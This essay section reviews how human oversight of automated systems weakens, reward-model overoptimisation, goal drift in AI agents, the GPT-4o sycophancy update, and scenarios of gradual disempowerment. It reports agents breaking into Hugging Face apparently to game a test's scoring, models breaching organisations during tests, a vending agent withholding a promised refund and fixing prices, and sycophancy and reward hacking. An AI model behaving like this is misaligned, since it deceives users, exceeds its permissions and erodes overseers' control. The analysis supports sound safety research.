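Many of the causes are practical, such as a lack of time. A reviewer with an eight-hour day and 40 files has 12 minutes for each. If automation increases the load to 160 files, she has three minutes for each. Automation also commonly reduces the number of reviewers, since organizations often buy these systems to save on staff. Michigan's unemployment agency reportedly cut about a third of its staff around the time it introduced its automated fraud-detection system.

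The expense of checking is harder to justify when outcomes take a long time to appear. If a lender needs two years to learn whether a loan was good, its managers see the expense of careful review every month but see the benefit much later, if at all. Reviewers also can't improve if they never learn which of their approvals were mistakes.

Some reviewers find faults but can't act on them, like the Australian aged-care assessors who aren't allowed to change a funding level. Others have the authority but rarely use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three groups with different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In 2015, a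 year after the system began, the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that staff changed fewer than one in a hundred of the algorithm's results. The low rate therefore did not follow a long decline.

Reviewers may also check carefully for something other than what the public expects. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025). Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some saw recommendations from a system without that feature, and some saw no recommendations. The professionals showed no preference for the fair recommendations over the unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

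### Rules that require a human

Many laws respond to the risks of automation by requiring a person to supervise the system or make the final decision. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and rarely improve the overall result. He argues that the policies therefore do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can justify an otherwise unacceptable algorithm by pointing to the person overseeing it, then blame that person when it goes wrong.

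Green would require an agency to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed supervision works, and to submit its reasoning to democratic review. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the human supervisor. His first criticism has considerable experimental support. The second is harder to test, since nobody can observe which systems an agency would have rejected without the reassurance of a human supervisor.

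The EDPS paper makes a similar case through 12 common assumptions that it considers mistaken or unreliable:

- About the technology: a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- About people and machines together: automation does not influence human judgement; a decision is not automated if a person supervises it; that person has the authority to decide; people and machines do better together; people have suitable means to override the system; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for a system's faults.
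- About people: supervisors know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that fit their role.

The paper gives an example for each. On explanations, it cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. The clinicians chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. Other examples come from plane and car crashes, where a supervisor had seconds to react, so they are of little use for understanding supervision that weakens over years. The paper also concentrates on people who monitor decisions as a system makes them, which is case review rather than target review.

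### Do people override less over time?

Several recent papers argue that human control of AI systems weakens as people use them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI weakens the attention and judgement that supervision needs. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (Basir, 2026) lists the normalisation of deviance among the ways responsibility erodes in systems that run continuously. These arguments rest on theory and studies of other tasks, not on measurements of override rates.

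Few studies have measured this over time, but one did so in software development. On the code-sharing site GitHub, AI programs now propose changes that people review and can approve. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, followed 400 reviewers who had each handled at least ten such proposals between January and July 2025. On average, reviewers approved 30.5 percent in the first half of their reviews and 36.6 percent in the second. The approval rate rose for about half of the reviewers, fell for 28 percent, and did not change for the rest. Among the 173 with at least 20 reviews, it was 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.8 percent in the last.

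Growing complacency would produce this pattern, but so would better code. The programs may have improved during those months, or projects may have learned which tasks to give them. Yu and colleagues measured approvals without testing whether the approved code was sound. They expected careless reviewers to write vaguer comments, but the comments stayed about as long and as specific as before.

In Kentucky, by contrast, judges relied less on a risk score over time. A 2011 law made them consider the score when setting bail and encouraged them to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases and found that judges' bail decisions changed markedly at first, although releases rose only slightly. Over the following years, the judges drifted back towards their old habits.

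More overriding doesn't necessarily mean better checking. In another study of Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override lenient recommendations for moderate-risk defendants who were Black than for those who were White. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes an experiment in which judges followed a pretrial tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool.

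Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offer better evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which cases to investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has given most cases a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child will be removed from home or be the subject of another call. For some time a technical fault made some of its inputs appear as zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject its recommendation.

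These workers could see the family's records and had spoken to the caller, so they were better placed to check the scores than the doctors who reviewed the health algorithm's patients. The fault was also a bug in individual scores, which case review can find. The workers were not testing whether removal from home is a good stand-in for danger to a child. And the tool was new, so the study can't show whether they would have stayed as alert after ten years.

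Studies may disagree partly because they look at different kinds of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias comes mostly from cockpits, control rooms and diagnosis, where there is usually a right answer that a person could in principle know. People more often reject a machine's advice when it predicts what someone will do, as a bail score does. Doctors don't always absorb what a machine tells them either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of specialists whose patients had used the chatbot from those of specialists whose patients had not.

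### Seeing drift with hindsight

One objection to the idea of drift is that investigators read it into events after learning the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this kind of error in 1975 with an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. People who were told the outcome considered it more likely than people who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. An investigator who knows that a shuttle exploded may likewise see a clear path to disaster in decisions that looked reasonable at the time.

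Practice differs from written rules in almost every workplace, but investigators usually study the difference only after an accident. Nobody can say how dangerous practical drift is without knowing how many offices ignore a rule for years and come to no harm. Vaughan tried to avoid hindsight by relying on documents that engineers had written before the Challenger explosion. Her account gained support in 2003, when the investigation into the loss of the shuttle Columbia found that NASA had gradually come to accept damage from falling foam. However, that investigation also followed an accident, and it examined the same agency.

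Hindsight can't create a gap between measurements that people recorded year by year. Kentucky's pupils sat both tests before anyone compared the results, and drivers logged their fuel before researchers calculated how far official figures had fallen behind. Hindsight is a much stronger objection to explanations of why people stopped checking, because these usually depend on interviews and documents that investigators collect after a failure. The records of Kentucky's bail decisions and GitHub's approvals are more reliable, because courts and software logged each decision as people made it. Over time, Kentucky's judges followed the machine's advice less often, while people on GitHub approved a machine's work more often.

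## Do AI models and agents drift in the same way?

Drift in AI is hard to study because the systems may change during the study, as the programs whose proposals people approved on GitHub may have done over seven months. Kentucky used its school test for six years and Europe used its old emissions test for longer, but AI companies replace their leading models within months. A gap can still widen while developers train a model, or while an AI agent (a model that carries out many steps with tools and little human direction) works on one long task. Drift that lasted for years would have to be in something that carries over from one model to the next, such as the training target, the data developers reuse, or the way staff check and approve a release.

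### Training against a reward model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to give answers that people prefer. They can't ask people to judge millions of answers, so they collect a smaller number of comparisons, in which someone picks the better of two answers. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model can score any answer, and its score becomes the target. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of the n answers it writes to each question.

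In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens as this optimisation continues. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised answers for a smaller model's score, the proxy, and recorded the gold model's score for the same answers.

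Both scores rose at first. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed this formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. (d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n.) The researchers chose the formula from results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it went on to predict results for up to 60,000. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it gives:

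| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A developer who saw only the proxy score would have no reason to stop at 150.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve with a slightly different formula. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold scores. Normally distributed noise in the scores can't explain the fall, because it would only make the gain smaller than it looked, as it did for the college that became more selective. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal kind of Goodhart's law, in which optimised answers become unlike those the reward model learned from, so its scores become a less reliable measure of their quality.

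Developers can slow this by collecting fresh comparisons and training a new reward model as they go. Under simplifying assumptions, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds of retraining, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

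The 2022 experiment used models that are now old and small. It also treated the gold model's choices as correct by definition, so it did not capture the mistakes people sometimes make in real training when they choose an answer that only looks like what they want.

### Newer tests of the curve

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no single right answer to check against. Developers can instead write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for each question, and have a language model judge which criteria an answer meets. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models this way with a low-cost judge. Every 20 training steps, they also had a stronger judge from a different company grade answers to questions outside the training set.

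The stronger judge is also a model, and it may be stricter than the weaker one. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret only how the gap between the judges changes, not its size. A judge that is always too strict by the same amount would lower its whole curve, but this could not make the curve fall while the other judge's curve rises. The researchers acknowledge that this argument fails if the stronger judge's errors change as the answers change. They also found that the trained model's answers had become more uniform, as if it were following a template.

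In two other accounts, the reward can be compared with correct answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and tested it on 84 left out of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose reward gave partial credit for answers that overlapped with the correct one.

| Task | What the proxy did | What the other measure did |
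|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, 8-billion-parameter model | Rose to 72% | Peaked at 31.2% near step 240, about 28% by step 600 |
| Science questions, same model | Kept rising | Peaked at 67.5% near step 200, about 46% by step 600 |
| Legal questions, steps 15 to 45 | Rose from −0.35 to −0.09 | Accuracy fell from 50% to 33% |
| Search agent | Held at 0.50 | Exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9% |

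By the end of its training, the legal model no longer gave correct answers to 141 of 320 questions that it had answered correctly before, and it newly answered only four correctly. Its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The search agent's case is less well documented because the guide gives only the figures in the table. Its reward did not rise, so it is a useful warning that a steady proxy can hide a decline as well as a rising one can.

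An imperfect proxy does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the top one does no harm. The paper notes that other proxies can lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. The legal model may be a case of immediate decline, since its accuracy was already falling between the earliest checkpoints.

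How far developers can optimise before the peak depends on how much data they have about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They derived a limit on how much any method can gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

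K is the divergence the developer allows (the square of d above), M is the number of comparisons, σ is how much the quality of answers varies, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. Once K is larger than the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the limit; only more data can, and it does so slowly. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by about 40 percent.

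Their measurements fit this pattern closely, although for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fits about as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training one, and they have not yet tested the result with human preferences.

The experiments that follow a model through training show metric drift, but it happens within a few hundred training steps. Developers can also go back to an earlier version, while a school system can't undo the effects of drift on its pupils. To choose the right version, developers need a measure other than the reward. In the medical experiment, the stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the cheap one, so the researchers could afford it only for occasional checks.

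### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, without a gold model to measure what people really wanted. Users soon noticed that the new version flattered them and praised bad ideas, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often like an answer that agrees with them, so a thumbs-up has some of the same faults as a like on Facebook.

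Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a comparison with the old one seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether a model was ready measured sycophancy, so no figures supported the testers' unease. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

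The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The fault came with a single release and lasted less than a week, so this was a case of a new target that fit poorly from the start, rather than drift. Users could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before, and many complained publicly.

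A slower change would have been harder to notice. OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. If each had made the model slightly more flattering, testers could have missed the change, just as managers in the invented housing department could have missed the growing gap. No published evidence shows that GPT-4o changed in this way.

### Goal drift during one long task

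An agent can also depart from its instructions while the model stays the same. It works from a running record, called its context, which contains its original instructions and everything it has read and done since. As the record grows, the instructions become a smaller part of it. Researchers use the term "goal drift" for a gradual departure from the assigned goal. It differs somewhat from metric drift because the agent stops pursuing its target, whereas in metric drift people or systems pursue the target too well.

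In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated stock trading. Four models that are now old managed portfolios for an invented company. Each had a goal, such as maximising profit, and a budget to invest every quarter. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news and emails that pushed it towards a competing goal, such as lower emissions, but never directly told it to change its goal. The researchers ran every version with 20 different random selections of messages.

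Their score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal. A fall from 80 to 60 percent gives a score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, so even the best agent moved about half of its budget away from the goal or left it unspent. When the goal was to reduce emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and completely ignore the other one reduced drift significantly for every model. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then stayed almost perfectly on its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) in the hardest setting.

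These scores measure how agents respond to pressure, and don't show that an agent left alone would drift. Another version of the experiment comes closer to testing that. The agent had to pursue profit as a temporary step towards cutting emissions, then recognise when it had made enough money and switch back. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents kept investing for profit afterwards or failed to sell the polluting companies they had bought. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents increasingly repeat patterns in their own record as it grows.

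Newer agents resist the pressure better but can pick up drift from others. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models mostly kept to the goal in a similar trading simulation. But when they were given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. This matters for long-running systems because a company that replaces its model may give the new one its predecessor's notes and unfinished work, and the drift would then continue. So far the evidence comes from a simulation in which the researchers arranged the handover.

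Simulated businesses test agents for longer, and without constant pressure to change goals. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave agents $500 to run a vending machine and charged them $2 a day. The agents ordered stock by email and set prices. A single run could use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while a person who tried the same task ended with $844.

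All the models had runs that went badly wrong. An agent might misread a delivery date, try to sell goods that had not arrived, and never recover. One concluded that its business had closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These failures were not clearly connected to when the agent's record became too long for the model to read at once. They look more like a single mistake that the agent builds on than a gradual decline.

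By early 2026, agents could run a harder version of the simulation for a full simulated year. Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned its starting $500 into about $8,000 on average. It also promised a customer a refund and deliberately didn't pay it, and it organised price-fixing in a version with competing machines. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so the target left out honesty from the start. The agent kept to its goal, which shows that goal drift and a poor proxy are separate problems.

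### Reports from production

Simulations can't show what happens when agents work for real customers for months. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes seven kinds of failure in large commercial systems, most of which left the usual monitoring figures looking healthy. In the one closest to metric drift, a system ranked content by predicted engagement. Clicks increased and the model's accuracy held steady, but session quality and the share of users who returned declined. Staff took several weeks to detect this, partly because different teams were responsible for the figures on clicks and returning users.

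Pandey's account is plausible and closely resembles what happened at the large platforms, but it is thinly documented. Pandey is a single independent researcher who names no company and publishes no production data. The system also ranked content rather than carrying out tasks as an agent would. Several of the other failures had abrupt causes, such as a slow database that made the software use old or incomplete records.

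The paper's experiments use artificial data, and none of them tests the engagement case. The nearest one simulates five weeks in which a system's output narrows from 20 categories to three. Pandey set accuracy to stay between 86 and 88 percent, so the experiment can't show that accuracy figures would miss such a change in practice. One of the proposed warning signs, a measure of how evenly the output is spread, falls in the third week and almost recovers in the fourth, although the range of content has not widened. The account is therefore a reason to look for slow drift in deployed systems, but weak evidence of how common it is.

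The best-documented agent failures of 2026 were abrupt. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber-security tasks broke into the AI platform Hugging Face within three days. The research organisation METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. The case is therefore relevant to how agents behave when given a target, but nobody has shown that a gap between the score and the intended goal had been widening beforehand. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. Some of these tests dated back to April, so checking was slow, but the setup errors happened at specific times rather than developing gradually.

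### How users approve and interrupt agents

Agents usually ask permission before certain actions, such as changing files. This form of case review can become tedious. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many requests that they stop paying attention. They also cite research on experienced programmers who take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They give no figures on how often fatigue leads people to approve a mistake.

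*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without asking permission more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more. New users let it act without asking in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. New users interrupted it in about 5 percent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), and experienced users in about 9 percent. The greater autonomy that experienced users gave the agent may therefore not be a sign of complacency.

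Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The two figures can rise together because someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing, whereas someone who has switched off the requests has to interrupt. More interruptions may therefore replace refusals without adding scrutiny. The experienced users also chose to keep using the product, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

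A fall in the number of interventions is just as hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. In another post from 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate would be reasonable if 93 percent of the requests were sound, but alarming if only 80 percent were. As with the approvals on GitHub, nobody can tell complacency from justified trust without checking a sample of what people approved.

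### From tired approval to training signal

Careless approval can let mistakes through, and it could also affect later models, because companies can use people's reactions to train them. Mitchell and colleagues propose that this could create a feedback loop. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads smoothly. The developer treats the approval as a sign of success, and training makes such plans more common. Agents then write more confident summaries with less detail, so overseers have less to examine and pay even less attention.

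In this invented example, reviewers see two kinds of plan:

| Plan | Alert reviewers approve, % | Tired reviewers approve, % |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, with a detailed explanation | 85 | 75 |
| Flawed, with a short and confident summary | 35 | 85 |

Training on the approvals would favour sound plans when the reviewers were alert and flawed ones when they were tired. The approval rate could rise from one model to the next even as the plans got worse. No developer would have to intend this, and replacing the model would not end it, because the fault would be in the approvals and how the company used them. If this loop exists, it could produce drift in AI systems that lasts for years.

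Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and do not test it. Experiments on automation complacency support the claim that people monitor reliable machines less closely. The GPT-4o update suggests that training on users' approval can make a model more agreeable, but those users were chatting with a model, and there is no evidence that fatigue affected their ratings. There is also still no evidence that approvals from tired overseers affect training enough to change how agents present their plans, or that the new presentation makes overseers less careful.

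Developers also have ways to weaken the loop. They can leave routine approvals out of the training data, or reward an agent for code that passes independent tests. Many now replace human ratings with ratings from other models, which don't get tired. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this also makes human feedback less likely to correct a system that is going wrong. They accept training on people's preferences only if someone checks the approvals against independent measures of how good the oversight was.

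### Models that rate other models

The experiments on reward models already depend on this kind of automated judgement, because their gold standards are models too. Companies also use it to measure their own progress. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The company noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

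Nothing suggests that this measure has drifted, and people could hardly classify so much work by hand. But the ratings are not an independent outcome measure, because models from the same company do part of the work and also judge who led it, and they may share blind spots about what counts as leading. The reported share can also change when a company changes the rating model, even if the work stays the same. To tell whether the work itself had changed, people would have to rate a random sample from both months without seeing the model's ratings.

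## Could slow, unnoticed divergence lead to a catastrophe?

Each gap described so far affected one activity, such as testing cars or paying benefits, and somebody eventually noticed it. Some AI researchers fear that similar gaps could open in most of a society's institutions at once, and that people could lose the ability to close them. The worst result would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. People might survive such a catastrophe and even live comfortably, but have no real influence over their future.

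### Christiano's argument

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, starts with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Trial and error is little use for that, because the result takes years to appear and is hard to recognise. Christiano's argument then runs as follows:

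1. Trial and error works best for goals that people can measure easily and soon.
2. Machine learning increases this advantage, because it can try far more strategies than people can.
3. Institutions will use it to pursue proxies, and the proxies will part from what people want. Police forces, for example, might make the public feel safer by suppressing complaints and hiding their failures.
4. People will improve the proxies for a while, but the whole system will become too complex for them. They will hand this job to machines as well, and those machines will need a measurable goal of their own.
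5. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals will together resist any large attempt at repair.

The third step is metric drift in many institutions at once. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which turns drift from a fault that people can correct into one that they can't. Suppose the invented housing department lets software revise its repair target every year, and judges the software by whether tenants' complaints fall. The software might choose targets that lead to better repairs, or targets that lead staff to make complaining harder. Someone has to find out which, and if the department automates that check, someone has to check the new software too.

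Christiano doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether things were going well. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), he said a later correction might fail because people who had delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion machine employees would have nobody else to do it. The machines could also stop them from taking it back.

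He presents all this as a danger "if we fail to solve intent alignment", which means making AI systems that try to do what their users want. (The second half of the post is about systems that seek influence for themselves and cause a sudden breakdown, which is a separate problem from drift.)

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think that solving intent alignment would not be enough. Their argument depends on why institutions serve people in the first place, and they make six claims:

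1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where institutions already gain from harming people, AI will help them do so more effectively.
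5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for instance when rich companies influence the law.
6. If all these systems drift far enough together, people will lose the power to command resources or change course, perhaps permanently.

An invented example illustrates the second and third claims. A government spends $10 billion a year on schools, and the better-educated workers pay an extra $12 billion a year in tax. The government therefore has a financial reason to fund the schools, even if no official cares about children. If AI takes over most jobs and the extra tax falls to $2 billion, the schools cost the government a net $8 billion a year. It then keeps funding them only if voters insist or officials think they are worth the money.

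Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to other institutions. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, so companies mostly sell to people who earn their money by working. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse an order. Ideologies that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out with those people, but they might not if machines could keep spreading them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025 on the paper, especially praises this last point.

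The main historical evidence for the second claim is an analogy with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Because these states depend less on taxing their citizens, they have less need to listen to them. The comparison is reasonable, but Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. It was already a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that existing institutions can survive a change in how the state earns its money. However, Norway still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs them at all.

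In the milder outcome the paper describes, relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy but gradually lose their say over what the economy does. Output might grow quickly while more and more of it went to projects that served no human purpose. National income would then become an increasingly poor proxy for human welfare. In the more severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, people could no longer reliably get necessities because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

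### Sudden and accumulated catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive kind results from a single sudden event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

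Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, fabricated content has made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. A cyberattack using AI then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate, so regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

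Only part of this scenario involves drift. Criminals and hostile governments do much of the damage on purpose, for example by attacking power grids or designing pathogens. Drift could still make such a collapse more likely if institutions kept reporting good results while losing the ability to cope with a shock. The Texas City refinery, for example, had a low injury rate until it exploded. Kasirzadeh's catastrophe would also be obvious once it began, whereas Christiano's might never be.

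Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world within weeks, but weaker evidence that recovery would fail, because most economies recovered.

### Would people notice and resist?

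In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. He later had a computer use it to choose his diet, and promised to eat whatever it recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* cites the story as a precedent against Christiano's argument, because Dantzig had a powerful new tool and a bad proxy but came to no harm.

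500 gallons of vinegar would be hard to overlook, but drift is harder to reject when each step looks like a small extension of the last. In a comment on *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020), Donald Hobson imagines an AI system that has to reduce crime. It could start with education programmes and cuts to lead pollution and end by rewiring people's brains, and he sees no sharp line between the two.

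Jedlička (2026) gives a more developed version of the objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, treats people as onlookers and includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In the past, people who lost out to new technology organised against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. People also react to what they expect, so a widely believed forecast of disempowerment could prove false because it led them to prevent it.

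This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which society declines steadily, but it overstates what the two papers leave out. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk shows temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and say it might fail because a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early. Jedlička's examples also show resistance more clearly than correction. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the looms and threshing machines stayed.

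Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps may not escape the next one. He concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. The remaining dispute is therefore over how likely disempowerment is and how smoothly it would happen. His mechanisms work best when people can see what they are losing, such as a job, so they would work less well in the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which most people are getting richer.

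### Would rivals, courts and voters punish failure?

A company that serves its customers badly should lose them to a competitor, and a badly run country should fall behind its neighbours. Jedlička adds that the European Union, the United States and China have such different institutions that they will adopt AI in different ways and at different speeds. Some countries might then keep people in charge, and everyone else could see how those countries fared.

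Christiano answers that countries which hold back will fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues agree, and quote MacInnes and others, who concluded in a 2024 study of competition between states that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

Competition exposes some gaps between metrics and reality but not others. An army whose readiness figures drift away from its real strength may lose a war, which would reveal the error. But no rival gains anything by pointing out that a country's figures on elderly care have drifted away from how its elderly people live. Competition can therefore force institutions to measure their strength accurately without ensuring that they serve people well. Citizens' welfare used to matter in such contests because healthy, educated people made better workers and soldiers, but Kulveit and colleagues expect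 AI to break that link.

Courts and elections don't depend on that link. Kulveit and colleagues reply that using one institution to restrain another can move the problem from one to the other. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would no longer depend on employers, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Companies would also use their growing wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

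The treatment of pensioners is a reason to doubt that this would leave people powerless. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many rich democracies treat them generously, in part because they vote in large numbers. So votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least in countries where most other adults still work. It is unclear whether votes would be enough if nobody's labour were needed, because no country has been in that position.

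### Could AI itself reveal the gap?

AI could also make outcomes easier to measure. In the invented housing department, software could phone every tenant a month after each repair, instead of inspectors visiting 300 addresses a year. Kulveit and colleagues themselves want better forecasting tools and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests.

Christiano's fourth step is the main reply to this. Whoever builds the measuring system has to judge it by something, and that judgement can also drift. This is a real difficulty, but some automated checks are still useful. In the experiment on medical advice, a stronger judge from another company detected a decline that the training score didn't show. People can also inspect a random sample of repairs themselves to find out whether the software's phone calls give accurate results. The fourth step holds only if people can no longer judge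 even a sample, which may be true of complex legislation or advanced research but is unlikely for simple repairs such as fixing a leaking tap.

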